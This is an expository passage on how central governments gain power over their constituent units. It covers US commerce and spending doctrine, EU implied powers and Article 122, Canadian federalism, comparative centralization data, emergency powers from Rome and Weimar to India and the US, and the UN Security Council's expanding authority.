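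Riedl's procedure comes closest to what the German court already does. It gives the center a chance to correct itself, but this takes time. The PSPP reference alone took almost 17 months, while the bond purchases went on. The procedure also leaves open who decides whether a court has abused it. The Court of Justice can disqualify its critics if it decides, but if each national court decides for itself, Poland's Tribunal would have ruled that it had done nothing wrong. Lenaerts and Riedl both recommend dialogue, but they disagree about who has the final say when dialogue fails.

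Leaving that question open can encourage restraint on both sides. Weiler compared the German court's position after Maastricht to nuclear deterrence, in which each side holds back for fear of open conflict. Riedl credits an earlier German threat with pushing the Court of Justice to take fundamental rights seriously. In 1974 the German court said it would check EU law against German rights for as long as European protection fell short, and in 1986 it suspended this review because protection had improved. The threat was believable, and both courts wanted the common legal order to survive. Such deterrence does little against a court whose government gains from the conflict, as Poland's did in 2021.

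## How listed powers grow through interpretation and money

The list of powers in Article I, Section 8 of the United States Constitution has not changed since 1788. Congress now relies on it to regulate factory wages, farm output and plants people grow at home for their own use, though the list mentions none of them. Courts allowed much of this growth by reading a few phrases broadly, and Congress added to it by offering states money with conditions attached. The EU's powers have grown in similar ways. In Canada, though, the provinces gained power relative to a central government that looked much stronger on paper.

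### Implied powers

In 1816 Congress chartered a national bank. Maryland taxed the bank's Baltimore branch, and its cashier, James McCulloch, refused to pay. The constitution does not mention banks, so Maryland argued that Congress had no power to create one.

Chief Justice John Marshall upheld a national bank in the US Supreme Court's *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819). He noted that the Articles of Confederation, the country's first constitution, had kept for the states every power not "expressly" given to Congress. The Tenth Amendment leaves that word out, so Congress can have implied powers. He added that nobody writing a constitution "intended to endure for ages to come" could foresee every means a government would need (Street Law, *McCulloch v. Maryland / Excerpts from the Unanimous Opinion*, 2020). Congress has listed powers to tax, to borrow and to pay armies, and a bank helps with all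 of these.

Maryland argued that "necessary" in the Necessary and Proper Clause, which ends the list, meant indispensable. Marshall pointed out that the constitution says "absolutely necessary" elsewhere, and the US Supreme Court read the word as closer to "appropriate". A law is therefore valid if its aim falls within a listed power and its means suit that aim and break no prohibition. Congress decides how much it needs those means. Marshall promised to strike down any law that used a listed power as a pretext, but a pretext is hard to prove.

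Some doctrine of this kind seems unavoidable. The constitution lets Congress set up post offices but doesn't mention punishing mail robbers, one of Marshall's own examples. But it is hard to say where such a doctrine should stop. James Madison had signed the bank's charter as president and thought it constitutional, but Teaching American History's *McCulloch v. Maryland* reports his view that Marshall's reasoning left no "practical limit" on Congress. Madison wrote that because everything in an economy is connected, almost any law could count as a means to some listed end.

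### The commerce power

Congress may regulate commerce "among the several States". Until 1937 the Supreme Court usually treated farming, mining and manufacturing as production, which came before commerce and was for the states to regulate. It then began to uphold laws on any activity that substantially affected interstate commerce.

Roscoe Filburn's case tested how small a regulated activity could be. He kept cattle and poultry on a small Ohio farm and, according to the US Supreme Court's *Wickard v. Filburn* (1942), sold some of his wheat and used the rest for feed, flour and seed. According to Levy's *Wickard v. Filburn*, a bushel fetched 40 cents on the world market in 1941, while American growers could get a supported price of $1.16. To keep the price up, the government limited each farmer's crop. Filburn's allotment was 11.1 acres, but he sowed 23. The extra land yielded 239 bushels,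 and he owed a penalty of 49 cents on each.

Filburn objected that wheat he never sold was not commerce. The Court unanimously disagreed. A farmer who grows wheat for his own use buys less of it, and may sell some if the price rises. Filburn's own effect on the market was trivial, but many farmers did the same, and together they could move the national price. Congress could therefore regulate all of them.

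Adding up effects in this way makes the size of an individual activity irrelevant to the test. It also lets the power grow without further change in doctrine. As railroads, highways and national companies tie local markets together, more local activities affect prices elsewhere and so fall under the same rule.

In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Court applied the argument against a state that had chosen a different policy. California's voters had legalized medical cannabis in 1996, but federal agents destroyed six plants that a patient, Diane Monson, was growing at home. The Court held, by six votes to three, that Congress could ban such plants because home-grown cannabis, like Filburn's wheat, could affect a national market, even an illegal one. Justice Clarence Thomas dissented, arguing that if Congress could regulate this, it could regulate virtually anything. California still largely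 kept its policy, because the federal government depends on state and local police for most drug enforcement, and since 2014 Congress has barred the Justice Department from spending money to obstruct state medical cannabis laws.

The Court had started to set limits ten years before *Raich*. In *United States v. Lopez* (1995), it struck down a federal ban on guns near schools. According to Sikkenga's "Wickard v. Filburn", this was the first major law to fall on commerce grounds in more than fifty years. The government had argued that guns disrupt education and that badly educated workers produce less. Five of the nine justices answered that the same reasoning would let Congress run the schools. They held that carrying a gun was not an economic activity, so its effects could not be added up like those of growing wheat. In *United States v. Morrison* (2000), the same five struck down a federal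 right to sue over gender-motivated violence, although Congress had collected extensive evidence of its economic cost.

*NFIB v. Sebelius* (2012) concerned a law that made most Americans buy health insurance or pay a penalty. Five justices thought Congress could regulate people already engaged in commerce but could not order them to enter it. A different majority upheld the penalty as a tax.

These limits depend on the kind of activity, not on how much it affects commerce, and Congress has often found a way around them. In 1996 it passed the school gun ban again, limiting it to guns that had moved in interstate commerce or affected it, which covers nearly all guns. Even so, the Institute for Justice's *Wickard v. Filburn (1942)* goes too far in claiming that no distinction between interstate and intrastate commerce now limits Congress. The states still make most criminal and family law, though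 this may be as much because Congress has had little interest in doing so as because the Court has stopped it.

### Conditional grants

Congress can also pay states to adopt policies that it might have no power to impose. The Twenty-first Amendment leaves alcohol largely to the states, and South Dakota let 19-year-olds buy weak beer. In 1984 Congress told the secretary of transportation to withhold some highway money from any state with a drinking age below 21.

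In *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987), the Supreme Court voted seven to two to uphold a law withholding some highway money from states with a drinking age below 21. The Court held that federal spending must serve the general welfare, and that any conditions must be clear, related to the purpose of the money and otherwise constitutional. The pressure on states also must not amount to compulsion. The majority thought a drinking age was related closely enough to safe highways. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor disagreed, arguing that Congress could say how states should build roads but could not regulate the habits of everyone who might drive on them. South Dakota stood to lose 5 percent of its highway money, which was less than half a percent of its budget. By 1988 every state had a drinking age of 21.

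When a state refuses a federal grant, its residents still pay the taxes that fund it. Suppose they pay $100 million a year toward a program that would send $100 million back. If the state rejects the program's conditions, the money goes elsewhere, so to them the refusal looks much like a $100 million fine.

In *NFIB* the Court found for the first time that a condition on federal funding was coercive. Congress wanted the states to extend Medicaid, the health program for people with low incomes, to more adults. A state that refused could lose all its existing Medicaid money, on average more than a tenth of its budget. Seven justices thought this left states no real choice, and the Court let them refuse the expansion and keep their existing money. By 2025 forty states had accepted the expansion and ten had not. The Court did not say what share of a state's budget, between half a percent and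 a tenth, would make a condition coercive.

### The European Union

The EU's Court of Justice developed its own doctrine of implied powers in a dispute about truck drivers. In 1969 the European Community, the EU's predecessor, adopted common rules on drivers' hours. Its six members were also negotiating an agreement on the subject with other European countries, and in 1970 their governments decided in the Council to conclude it themselves. The Commission sued, although the founding treaty gave the Community no express power to make transport agreements.

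In *Commission of the European Communities v Council of the European Communities* (ERTA, 1971), the European Court of Justice held that the Community's power to make treaties could follow from its internal rules. Otherwise, members could use treaties to undermine what they had agreed among themselves. CVCE's *The 'effet utile' and the implied powers* explains that common rules also end members' freedom to make their own agreements in the field. The Commission lost the case because the talks had started before the Community had its rules, and changing the negotiator might have wrecked them. But the doctrine survived, so a government that votes for an internal EU law may also give up part of its foreign policy.

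Article 352 TFEU looks more like the Necessary and Proper Clause. It allows measures needed to reach one of the treaties' objectives where the treaties have not provided the powers. Unlike the American clause, it requires every government and the European Parliament to agree. Governments used an earlier version freely from the 1970s, for example to protect wild birds in 1979, before the treaties mentioned the environment. In 1996 the Court of Justice refused to let the Community use it to join the European Convention on Human Rights, because that would have amounted to amending the treaty. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled in its Lisbon judgment that the German government may not vote for such a measure until both the Bundestag and the Bundesrat have approved it by law.

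The internal-market power in Article 114 has no such veto. Measures under it normally need the support of 55 percent of the member states, representing 65 percent of the population, which gives the Commission good reason to prefer it. The United Kingdom argued that creating an agency for network security required the unanimity clause, but the Court of Justice disagreed in 2006.

Germany brought the *Tobacco Advertising* case, and the judgment of 2000 remains the Court's best-known limit on Article 114. Three years later the EU banned tobacco advertising again, but only in newspapers, on the radio and online. Germany sued again, arguing that local newspapers hardly cross borders either, and lost in 2006. Weatherill calls the resulting case law a "drafting guide" for legislators. The phrase also fits *Lopez*, after which Congress kept its gun ban by adding a few words.

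### Six federations since their founding

Landmark cases are a poor guide to the overall trend, because they leave out whatever legislatures did without a lawsuit. Dardanelli, Kincaid and colleagues (2019), in *Conceptualizing, Measuring, and Theorizing Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations*, describe a way to measure that trend. They scored Australia, Canada, Germany, India, Switzerland and the United States every ten years from their founding to 2010, counting Germany and India from their postwar constitutions. In each of 22 policy fields, they rated separately who made the law and who carried it out, from 1 (exclusively the central government) to 7 (exclusively the constituent units). Five more scores covered money, including the share of the units' revenue that came from their own sources and the strictness of the conditions on central grants. They admit that the scoring involves judgment,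 and they asked outside experts to check it.

*Dynamic De/Centralization in Federations* (2019) analyzes the 3,871 scores, which mostly confirm the old suspicion that central governments gain power over time. Every change in lawmaking power in Australia and Switzerland favored the center, as did 89 percent of those in the United States. More than three-quarters of all such changes moved a score by only one point. By 2010 five of the six countries averaged about 3 for lawmaking, meaning that the center predominated, while Canada was one point less centralized.

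| Federation | Overall change | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Large centralization | Court rulings, central laws that set a framework for the states, and some conditional grants |
| Switzerland | Large centralization | Constitutional amendments and framework laws |
| Australia | Large centralization | Court rulings and conditional grants |
| Germany | Small centralization from a centralized start | Constitutional amendments and ordinary laws |
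| India | Small centralization from a centralized start | Constitutional amendments and court rulings |
| Canada | Slight decentralization from a centralized start | Court rulings and ordinary laws |

Lawmaking on welfare, the environment and agriculture moved furthest toward the center, while schools and policing remained the most local. In most of the six federations, the units lost less control over money and administration than over lawmaking, so they increasingly carry out policies the center has designed. Mueller and Fenna (2022) call this a slow "Germanisation". The units keep some room to adapt a policy to local conditions, but have much less room to choose a different one.

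Constitutional design explained surprisingly little. The units hold the residual powers in Australia, Switzerland and the United States, which centralized heavily, while the center holds them in Canada, which did not. Requiring a referendum for constitutional change did not prevent centralization in Australia or Switzerland. Design had more effect on how centralization happened than on how far it went. Six cases are too few to isolate any single cause, and the sample contains only stable democracies, but the result gives reason to doubt that a well-drafted list of powers can restrain the center by itself.

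### Canada

Canada's founders gave the federal government a power over "trade and commerce" that, unlike the American one, does not mention crossing internal borders. They also let it veto provincial laws. According to the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Judicial Committee of the Privy Council* (2019), the founders meant the provinces to be little more than "glorified municipal institutions".

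The Privy Council read the provincial power over "property and civil rights" broadly, which shrank both the federal trade power and the federal residual power. An early case concerned Ontario's rules for fire insurance. The Dictionary of Canadian Biography's *Constitutional Battles over Provincial Rights* recounts that John Gwynne, a centralist on Canada's Supreme Court, protested that the Privy Council was dispensing with the constitution. In 1896 the Privy Council confined the residual power to matters "unquestionably of Canadian interest and importance" (Canadian Course Readings, *Attorney General of Ontario v. Attorney General of Canada*).

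The Supreme Court of Canada (1936) rejected a federal scheme for marketing farm products because it also covered purely local trade. Six years later, in *Wickard*, the American court instead treated the connection between local and national trade as a reason to let Congress regulate both. In 1937 the Privy Council also struck down Canada's federal unemployment insurance because it affected the civil rights of employers and employees. It held that same year that Ottawa could not gain power over provincial subjects by signing treaties about them.

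Canadian judges were still enforcing the boundary between federal and provincial powers in 2011. Ottawa wanted a single national regulator for stocks and other securities, arguing that once-local markets had become national and created risks that only a national body could manage. In *Reference by Governor in Council concerning the proposed Canadian Securities Act*, the Supreme Court of Canada found the draft law invalid under the trade power. The judges accepted that the two levels' powers now often overlap, but, as TheCourt.ca's *Cooperative Federalism and The Securities Act Reference* explains, this bill would have overwhelmed the provincial power.

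Judges are only part of the explanation. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in Canada, 1867–2010*, Lecours (2019) thinks the courts were important early on but that the country's territorial diversity, above all Quebec nationalism, mattered more. Canada also started out centralized, so the central government had less power left to gain.

### Why centers grow

Economic integration is probably the most general cause. Once goods and people move freely, differences between local rules become expensive, and companies ask for a single rule. But integration does not always centralize power. Dardanelli and colleagues found that the arrival of motor vehicles helped centralize road transport in Australia and the United States but not in Canada.

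Voters' preferences help explain the difference. Germans have strongly preferred uniform policies, while many Canadians want their province to set its own. People everywhere came to expect more from government in the twentieth century, but they looked to the central government mainly where they identified with the whole country. Integration and voters' demands also reinforce each other, since people who move between units notice when services differ.

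The power to appoint judges explains only part of how central governments gained power. Judicial preferences clearly mattered in Australia, Canada and the United States, but neither Ottawa nor the provinces appointed the Privy Council's judges. Since the Supreme Court of Canada took over in 1949, its federally appointed judges have upheld several federal trade laws (Lee 2012), but they also unanimously blocked the securities bill. Switzerland centralized with hardly any help from judges, who must apply federal statutes even when they conflict with the constitution. In *Dynamic De/Centralization in the United States, 1790–2010*, Kincaid (2019) finds only a mild spurt of centralization in the 1930s and a much larger one in the 1960s and 1970s, a generation after *Wickard*. The Court had already allowed Congress to use these powers, but Congress still needed a political reason to do so.

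*Keynesian Federalism* proposes that judges tighten their doctrine to offset the constant pressure toward centralization, much as governments raise or cut spending to counter the business cycle. The securities ruling shows that judges can do this, though a court would need an agreed way to tell when the center has become too strong.

The center's larger tax base matters most in Australia, where the federal government first expanded its revenue and then used conditional grants to steer the states. The American pattern is similar but weaker. Conditional grants played almost no part in the other four federations, and the EU has acquired wide regulatory powers with a budget of about 1 percent of its members' income. Money is an effective way to enlarge a center's powers, but it doesn't seem to be necessary.

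### Usurped and invited growth

Scores of this kind show that power moved but not whether the units objected, and a center that gains power with their consent has not encroached on them. Dardanelli and Mueller report in *Dynamic De/Centralization in Switzerland, 1848–2010* that constitutional change was the main way power moved in Switzerland. Every Swiss amendment needs a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters. In Canada, all the provinces agreed in 1940 to an amendment giving Ottawa the power over unemployment insurance that the Privy Council had denied it.

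A court can limit central power even when the units want that power to grow. In *Morrison*, 36 states asked the Supreme Court to uphold the federal law, and only one asked it to strike the law down. The justices in the majority could reply that the limit also protects citizens, and that state officials have no right to waive it. That is a fair point, since officials may be glad to let the federal government pay for a problem or take the blame for it.

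*Raich* is closer to usurpation, because California's voters had chosen a policy and the center overrode it with a power that no state had knowingly granted. ERTA is similar, since the governments had decided to keep the negotiations for themselves. Conditional grants fall in between, since South Dakota raised its drinking age by its own law, but only after losing in court and facing a penalty for refusing. Much of the remaining growth in American federal power is hard to classify, because the states never voted on it as governments, though senators from every state took part in passing the laws.

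One way to tell the cases apart is to ask whether the units could have refused without punishment, and whether they could later take the power back. The Swiss cantons as a group could refuse the growth of federal power without punishment. Taking a power back is harder, because a canton that changes its mind needs another national majority. A canton that voted no loses the power just as California did, but it had accepted the procedure beforehand.

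## How emergencies enlarge the center

An emergency can enlarge a center in a day, while court rulings and amendments usually take years. This often happens under a clause that the units accepted when they joined. Normally, someone declares an emergency, the government gains extra authority, another body reviews its use, and the authority eventually expires. Any of these stages can fail. The person who declares the emergency may be the one who gains power from it. The extra authority may reach matters that have little to do with the danger. Reviewers may act too late, or depend on the government they are reviewing. And the authority may have no end date, while the only people able to end it want to keep it.

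### Rome and Weimar

The Roman Republic did not let the person who would hold emergency powers declare the emergency. When the Senate thought a crisis was too much for the two consuls, who could veto each other, it asked one of them to name a dictator. By custom, the consul named someone other than himself. The dictator had no colleague of equal rank and had to step down when the task was done, or after six months at most.

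Roman tradition records dozens of dictators between about 500 and 202 BC, many of them appointed for small jobs such as holding an election, and hardly any who tried to stay past their term. The early accounts are partly legend, but the office clearly worked for a long time. The term was limited to six months, which covered a campaigning season, and the soldiers were citizens who wanted to go home. By 82 BC soldiers depended on their general for land and pay. Sulla took Rome with such an army and had an assembly make him dictator with no time limit. He later resigned, but Julius Caesar, who became dictator for life in 44 BC, plainly didn't intend to. The six-month limit had held only while no commander had an army willing to help him break it.

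Germany's 1919 constitution gave the president too many of the decisions about emergency powers. Under Article 48, the president judged whether public order was seriously disturbed or in danger, and could then take whatever measures were necessary, including using the army and suspending seven basic rights. The Reichstag, the national parliament, could cancel any measure, but the president could dissolve the Reichstag.

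Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used the emergency powers in Article 48 of the Weimar constitution more than 130 times, at first mainly against uprisings and later also for economic policy. In July 1930 the Reichstag canceled a budget decree, so President Paul von Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag and issued a new version of the decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

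Prussia, with about three-fifths of the country's people, lost its government in the same way. In July 1932 Chancellor Franz von Papen, citing street violence, used Article 48 to depose its ministers. Prussia sued. In October a constitutional court ruled that the central government could run Prussia's administration for a time, but could not take away the ministers' right to represent Prussia in the upper house. Papen kept control of the police. After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hitler's government used Article 48 to issue a decree, in force until 1945, that suspended basic rights and allowed the central government to take over powers of the other Länder.

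The wording of Article 48 explains only part of this. From late 1930 the Social Democrats put up with decrees they could have helped to vote down, because they feared new elections would benefit the Nazis. A parliament with a majority willing to govern would have needed the article much less.

### The ratchet

The economic historian Robert Higgs argues in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that American government grew like a ratchet. It expanded in each crisis and shrank afterward, but not to where it would have been without the crisis. He is more concerned with the growth of the government's authority than with its spending. The Trading with the Enemy Act of 1917, for example, gave the president control over financial dealings in wartime. In March 1933, with the country at peace, Franklin Roosevelt relied on it to close every bank. Higgs thinks crises also change what people expect of government,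 which makes the next expansion easier.

Alan Peacock and Jack Wiseman had made a related argument about spending in *The Growth of Public Expenditure in the United Kingdom* (1961). In peacetime, they reasoned, the taxes voters will tolerate limit spending. A war makes people accept much higher taxes, and when it ends they are used to paying them, so the government can keep part of the revenue for other purposes. They called this the displacement effect. They also found that spending had moved from local to central government, with the local share falling from nearly half in 1910 to about a quarter in 1955.

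| Spending as a share of national output (approximate) | Before | Wartime peak | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom, all levels, First World War | 12% (1913) | 52% (1918) | 25% (mid-1920s) |
| United Kingdom, all levels, Second World War | 30% (1938) | 60% (1943) | 37% (1955) |
| United States, federal only, First World War | 1.5% (1916) | 23% (1919) | 3% (1925) |
| United States, federal only, Second World War | 10% (1940) | 43% (1944) | 11% (1948) |

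The British figures fit the theory fairly well, although some of the later spending was interest on war debt and pensions for veterans, which gave the government no new control over anyone. The American figures for the Second World War fit badly, because federal spending was almost back to its old level by 1948 and then rose again with the Korean War. Whether that counts as a ratchet depends on whether you treat the Cold War as part of the same emergency.

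Statistical tests have also produced conflicting results. Karen Rasler and William Thompson, in *War Making and State Making* (1985), found lasting increases in great powers' spending after global wars but not generally after smaller ones. Dick Durevall and Magnus Henrekson tested long British and Swedish data series in *The Futile Quest for a Grand Explanation of Long-Run Government Expenditure* (2011) and concluded that a ratchet could not account for the growth in spending. Sweden is difficult for any theory based on war to explain, since it stayed out of both world wars and still built one of the world's largest public sectors.

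A ratchet in authority is easier to find. In 1942 Australia's central government took over income tax from the states to pay for the war, under a law meant to expire soon after it ended. It kept the tax, and in 1957 the High Court upheld the main parts of the scheme without relying on the war. Canada's provinces also gave up their income taxes for the war, but Quebec brought its own back in 1954, and Ottawa lowered the federal tax there to make room for it. So a unit can reverse the ratchet if it wants its power back badly enough and the constitution still lets it act alone.

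### President's rule in India

Article 356 of India's constitution lets the central government dismiss a state's government and run the state itself if the president, acting on the cabinet's advice, is satisfied that the state's government cannot carry on according to the constitution. Both houses of parliament must approve within two months. Each approval lasts six months, and the total may not exceed three years. B. R. Ambedkar, who chaired the drafting committee, hoped the article would never be used.

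India's Sarkaria Commission, which the government set up to examine relations between the center and the states, counted 75 uses of President's rule by 1987: eight in the first fifteen years, nine in 1965–69, 19 in 1970–74, 21 in 1975–79 and 18 from 1980 to 1987. Some followed a real collapse, in which no party could form a majority, but others were partisan. In 1977 a new national government dismissed nine state governments run by the defeated Congress party, arguing that voters no longer supported them. Congress returned to power in 1980 and dismissed nine run by its opponents. Parliament's approval was a weak check because the party that had dismissed the state government usually controlled parliament. The Supreme Court declined to intervene in 1977.

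The Court changed course in *S. R. Bommai v. Union of India* (1994). The center had dismissed Bommai as chief minister of Karnataka in 1989, after some legislators wrote that they had withdrawn their support and the governor refused his request for a vote in the assembly. The nine judges held that courts can examine whether relevant material supported a dismissal, and that a government's majority should normally be tested by a vote in the assembly. They also held that the center may not dissolve an assembly until parliament has approved the takeover, and that courts can restore a wrongly dismissed government. But they upheld the dismissals of three Hindu nationalist governments that followed the destruction of the Ayodhya mosque in 1992, because secularism was part of the constitution's basic structure.

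By the time of the judgment, the center had used Article 356 about 100 times, or more than twice a year. Over the next 25 years it used it about 30 times. The judgment explains only part of the decline. From 1989 to 2014 most national governments were coalitions that relied on regional parties, which had good reason to oppose the dismissal of state governments. In 1999 the government had to give up its takeover of Bihar because it had no majority in the upper house, whose members the state legislatures elect. The courts have mattered most when they acted quickly. In 2016 Uttarakhand's assembly held a confidence vote on the Supreme Court's orders within weeks of the chief minister's dismissal, and he won and returned to office. In October 2005 the court ruled that the center had wrongly dissolved Bihar's assembly that May, but voting for a new one was days away, so the judges let the election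 go ahead instead of restoring the old assembly.

### Article 122 in the European Union

The EU has no general state of emergency, but Article 122 TFEU gives it something close. The first paragraph lets the Council take measures "appropriate to the economic situation", and the second allows financial help to a member state in severe difficulty because of events beyond its control. The Council acts by qualified majority on a Commission proposal, so it needs neither the unanimity that Article 352 requires nor the European Parliament's agreement, which Article 114 requires. The Parliament's research service describes the two paragraphs together as the basis of an EU emergency law (EPRS, 2025).

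In May 2010 the Council used Article 122 to create a €60 billion fund that lent to Ireland and Portugal during the euro crisis. That December national leaders agreed that a planned permanent rescue fund would make Article 122 unnecessary for this purpose, but in July 2015 the EU used the 2010 fund again for a bridging loan to Greece. During the pandemic the Council used the article to provide up to €100 billion in loans to protect jobs. It also used the article to create the recovery instrument behind a much larger program of EU borrowing, although every member state also had to ratify the borrowing. Kreilinger (2025), in *Article 122 TFEU*, counts five regulations based on the article in the twelve years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, then six in 2022 and 2023, five of them about energy.

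SAFE, the defense loan scheme the Council adopted in May 2025, is a strange emergency measure. It offers members up to €150 billion to buy arms together. According to the European Parliament's *Security Action for Europe (SAFE)*, payments can continue until the end of 2030, and borrowers have up to 45 years to repay. The Parliament supports the spending but sued over the legal basis in August 2025. According to the Council of the European Union's *Case before the Court of justice of the European Union C-560/25* (2025), the Parliament argues that SAFE is really industrial policy, for which the treaties have a separate article, and that the Council did not give adequate reasons for its choice of legal basis.

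That case was still open in August 2026, by which time Poland had received €6.6 billion. The Parliament has asked the judges to keep SAFE in effect until a replacement exists, so a win for the Parliament would mainly affect who decides next time. Arianna Vedaschi and Sergio Sulmicelli note in Verfassungsblog's *SAFE and Italy's Hesitation* (2026) that member states keep some control. Italy had reserved €14.9 billion but had not signed for any of it, partly because the spending needs approval from its own parliament.

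In December 2025 the Council went further and used Article 122 to keep up to €210 billion of the Russian central bank's money frozen. Until then, all 27 governments had to renew the freeze every six months or it would lapse, and Hungary had threatened to refuse. The new regulation passed against the votes of Hungary and Slovakia and has no end date. The Commission must review it every year, but Kreilinger explains that lifting the freeze takes a Commission proposal and a qualified majority, which fourteen governments are too few to form.

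The Council reasoned that Russia would spend the money on its war and on sabotage in Europe, which would damage the EU's economy. Til Leichsenring and Julia Popp sympathize with the aim, but reply in *From Security to Economics* (Verfassungsblog, 2025) that the regulation copies an existing sanction almost word for word, and that the EU had never before based sanctions on this article. Foreign policy requires unanimity, and the treaties forbid getting around that by using another power. Their legal argument is strong because almost any foreign threat has economic effects, so a power to deal with those effects could make the unanimity rule easy to avoid.

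Belgium, Italy, Bulgaria and Malta reportedly put on record that the decision should not become a precedent. Three days later the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, proposed using the same article to lend the money to Ukraine. The leaders chose ordinary EU borrowing instead.

Russia's central bank has asked the EU's General Court to annul the freeze, as Global Sanctions' *Russian Central Bank begins EU Court challenge to regulation freezing its assets* (2026) reports. It later brought a second case over the loan to Ukraine, according to Politis' *Russia's Central Bank Files Second Challenge at EU Court Over Frozen Assets* (2026). Leichsenring and Popp give Russia little chance but think an outvoted member state could win. Court review of Article 122 measures is also slow. In October 2022 the Council introduced a temporary tax on energy companies' surplus profits. The Court of Justice of the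 European Union's *Hearings* (2026) lists a hearing on 9 June 2026 about whether that tax was valid, long after the companies earned the profits it covered.

### Emergency statutes in the United States

American emergency law mostly moves power from Congress to the president, though this also affects the states. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, the president can use powers in many other statutes by declaring an emergency. The declaration lapses after a year unless the president renews it, which requires only a notice. About fifty emergencies were in force in early 2026. Most support sanctions on foreigners, and the oldest dates from the Iran hostage crisis of 1979.

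Congress originally gave itself the power to end an emergency by a vote of both houses. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled in an unrelated case that Congress cannot use such votes to bypass the president's veto, so ending an emergency against the president's wishes now takes a two-thirds vote in each house. In 2019 both houses voted twice to end the emergency that Donald Trump had declared to build a border wall. He vetoed both resolutions, and the emergency continued.

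The courts have done more to limit the powers that a declaration gives the president. In 2025 Trump imposed tariffs on most of the world under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which grew out of the 1917 law that Roosevelt had used on the banks. The 1977 act lets the president "regulate" imports. Small businesses and twelve states sued, and in *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026) the Supreme Court held, six to three, that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them. It did not decide whether trade deficits were an emergency. Trump promptly announced new tariffs under a 1974 trade law, which limits them to 15 percent and, unless Congress extends them, to 150 days.

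### Remedies

About nine in ten constitutions contain emergency provisions. *Emergencies: On the Misuse of Government Powers* (2022), by the economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt, compares deaths in natural disasters under different provisions, allowing for how severe each disaster was. More people died where the constitution gave the executive more advantages in an emergency, and results were also worse where emergencies were easier to declare. Bjørnskov and Voigt had expected the opposite. They think the most plausible explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext to gain power. Countries that give their executives such powers may also be badly governed in other ways, so the finding doesn't prove that the provisions cause deaths. But it is evidence against the usual defense of them, that a stronger executive will save more people.

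A sunset clause makes a power expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. Those who want to keep the power must win a vote, but renewal can become a habit. Congress gave sixteen sections of the Patriot Act of 2001 an expiry date. It made fourteen permanent in 2006 and kept renewing the other two until 2020. The UN Security Council's counterterrorism order of September 2001 had no end date. Courts can sometimes impose a time limit where lawmakers have not. The president of Italy's Constitutional Court told a conference of the Court of Justice of the European Union that his court had accepted temporary austerity measures but struck down several that became permanent, including a tax on energy companies and a freeze on public pay.

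In *The Emergency Constitution* (2004), the American legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposes making emergencies harder to renew each time. The president could act alone only until the legislature had time to meet. A simple majority could then extend the emergency for two months, 60 percent for two more, 70 percent for another two, and 80 percent after that. In a legislature of 100, 21 members could end an emergency after about six months. Under present American law, 34 of the 100 senators can keep one going by refusing to override a veto.

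The proposal has two weaknesses. A danger may last for years, and 21 members could then demand unrelated favors for their votes. It also does little where one party dominates, as Congress did in India after 1984, when it held more than three-quarters of the lower house. South Africa's constitution has a milder version, which requires a 60 percent vote for every extension after the first. During the pandemic, the government instead declared a "state of disaster" under an ordinary statute, and a minister extended it monthly for two years without needing those votes.

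Review by the units gives the decision to those with most to lose from a larger center. Germany adopted it after Weimar. If the federal government takes command of Land police to counter a threat to the democratic order, it must stop whenever the Bundesrat demands. It also needs the Bundesrat's consent before it can force a Land to carry out its legal duties. The Bundesrat decides by majority, so no single Land can use a veto to extract concessions from the others, as Hungary could over the Russian assets. But this also means that a Land can't block federal action alone. It needs the support of others who think they might be next, as Bavaria and Baden did when they joined Prussia's lawsuit in 1932.

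## How the UN Security Council moved from keeping peace to making law

The UN Charter has something like a global emergency clause, which lets the Security Council bind every member state when it finds a threat to peace. The Council rarely used this power before 1990. Since 2001 it has used it to set requirements, with no end date, for what all governments must put in their criminal codes, export laws and airport databases. The Council still has no soldiers or police of its own to enforce these requirements.

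### The power to find a threat

In Article 24 of the United Nations Charter, member states give the Security Council "primary responsibility" for international peace and security and agree that it acts on their behalf. In Article 25 they agree to carry out its decisions. A decision needs nine votes from the Council's fifteen members, and any of the five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) can veto it.

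The Council's strongest powers are in Chapter VII of the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council determines whether there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression. It can then order measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting off trade, or take military action under Article 42. Article 103 puts members' duties under the Charter above their duties under any other treaty. In 1992, the United States and the United Kingdom wanted Libya to hand over two Libyans whom they suspected of bombing an airliner over Lockerbie, in Scotland. Libya argued that an aviation treaty let it try the men at home. The Council ordered Libya to comply, and the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, refused Libya temporary protection because the order appeared to override the treaty under Article 103.

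The Charter does not define a "threat to the peace", so in practice the Council has *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*, the power to decide the extent of its own powers, which Europe's courts dispute. In 1992 it found a threat in the suffering caused by Somalia's civil war, in 1994 in the Haitian army's refusal to let an elected president return, and in 2014 in the Ebola epidemic, though it gave no binding orders about the disease. Article 2(7) bars the UN from matters "essentially within the domestic jurisdiction" of a state, but exempts enforcement measures under Chapter VII. Finding a threat therefore gives the Council its widest powers and removes the main protection for member states' internal affairs.

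### From sanctions to tribunals

During the Cold War the veto kept the Council from doing much. It imposed binding sanctions on only two countries, Rhodesia from 1966 and South Africa from 1977, both under white minority rule. In 1950 it recommended that members defend South Korea, which it managed only because the Soviet delegate was boycotting its meetings.

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and within four days the Council had banned nearly all trade with Iraq. In November it authorized the states helping Kuwait to use "all necessary means" if Iraq had not withdrawn by 15 January 1991. In Article 43 of the Charter, members undertook to make armed forces available to the Council under special agreements, but no state has ever concluded one, so the Council had to rely on an American-led coalition that it did not command. The authorization had no end date, and the United States and the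 United Kingdom cited it again when they invaded Iraq in 2003, over the objections of France, Russia and China.

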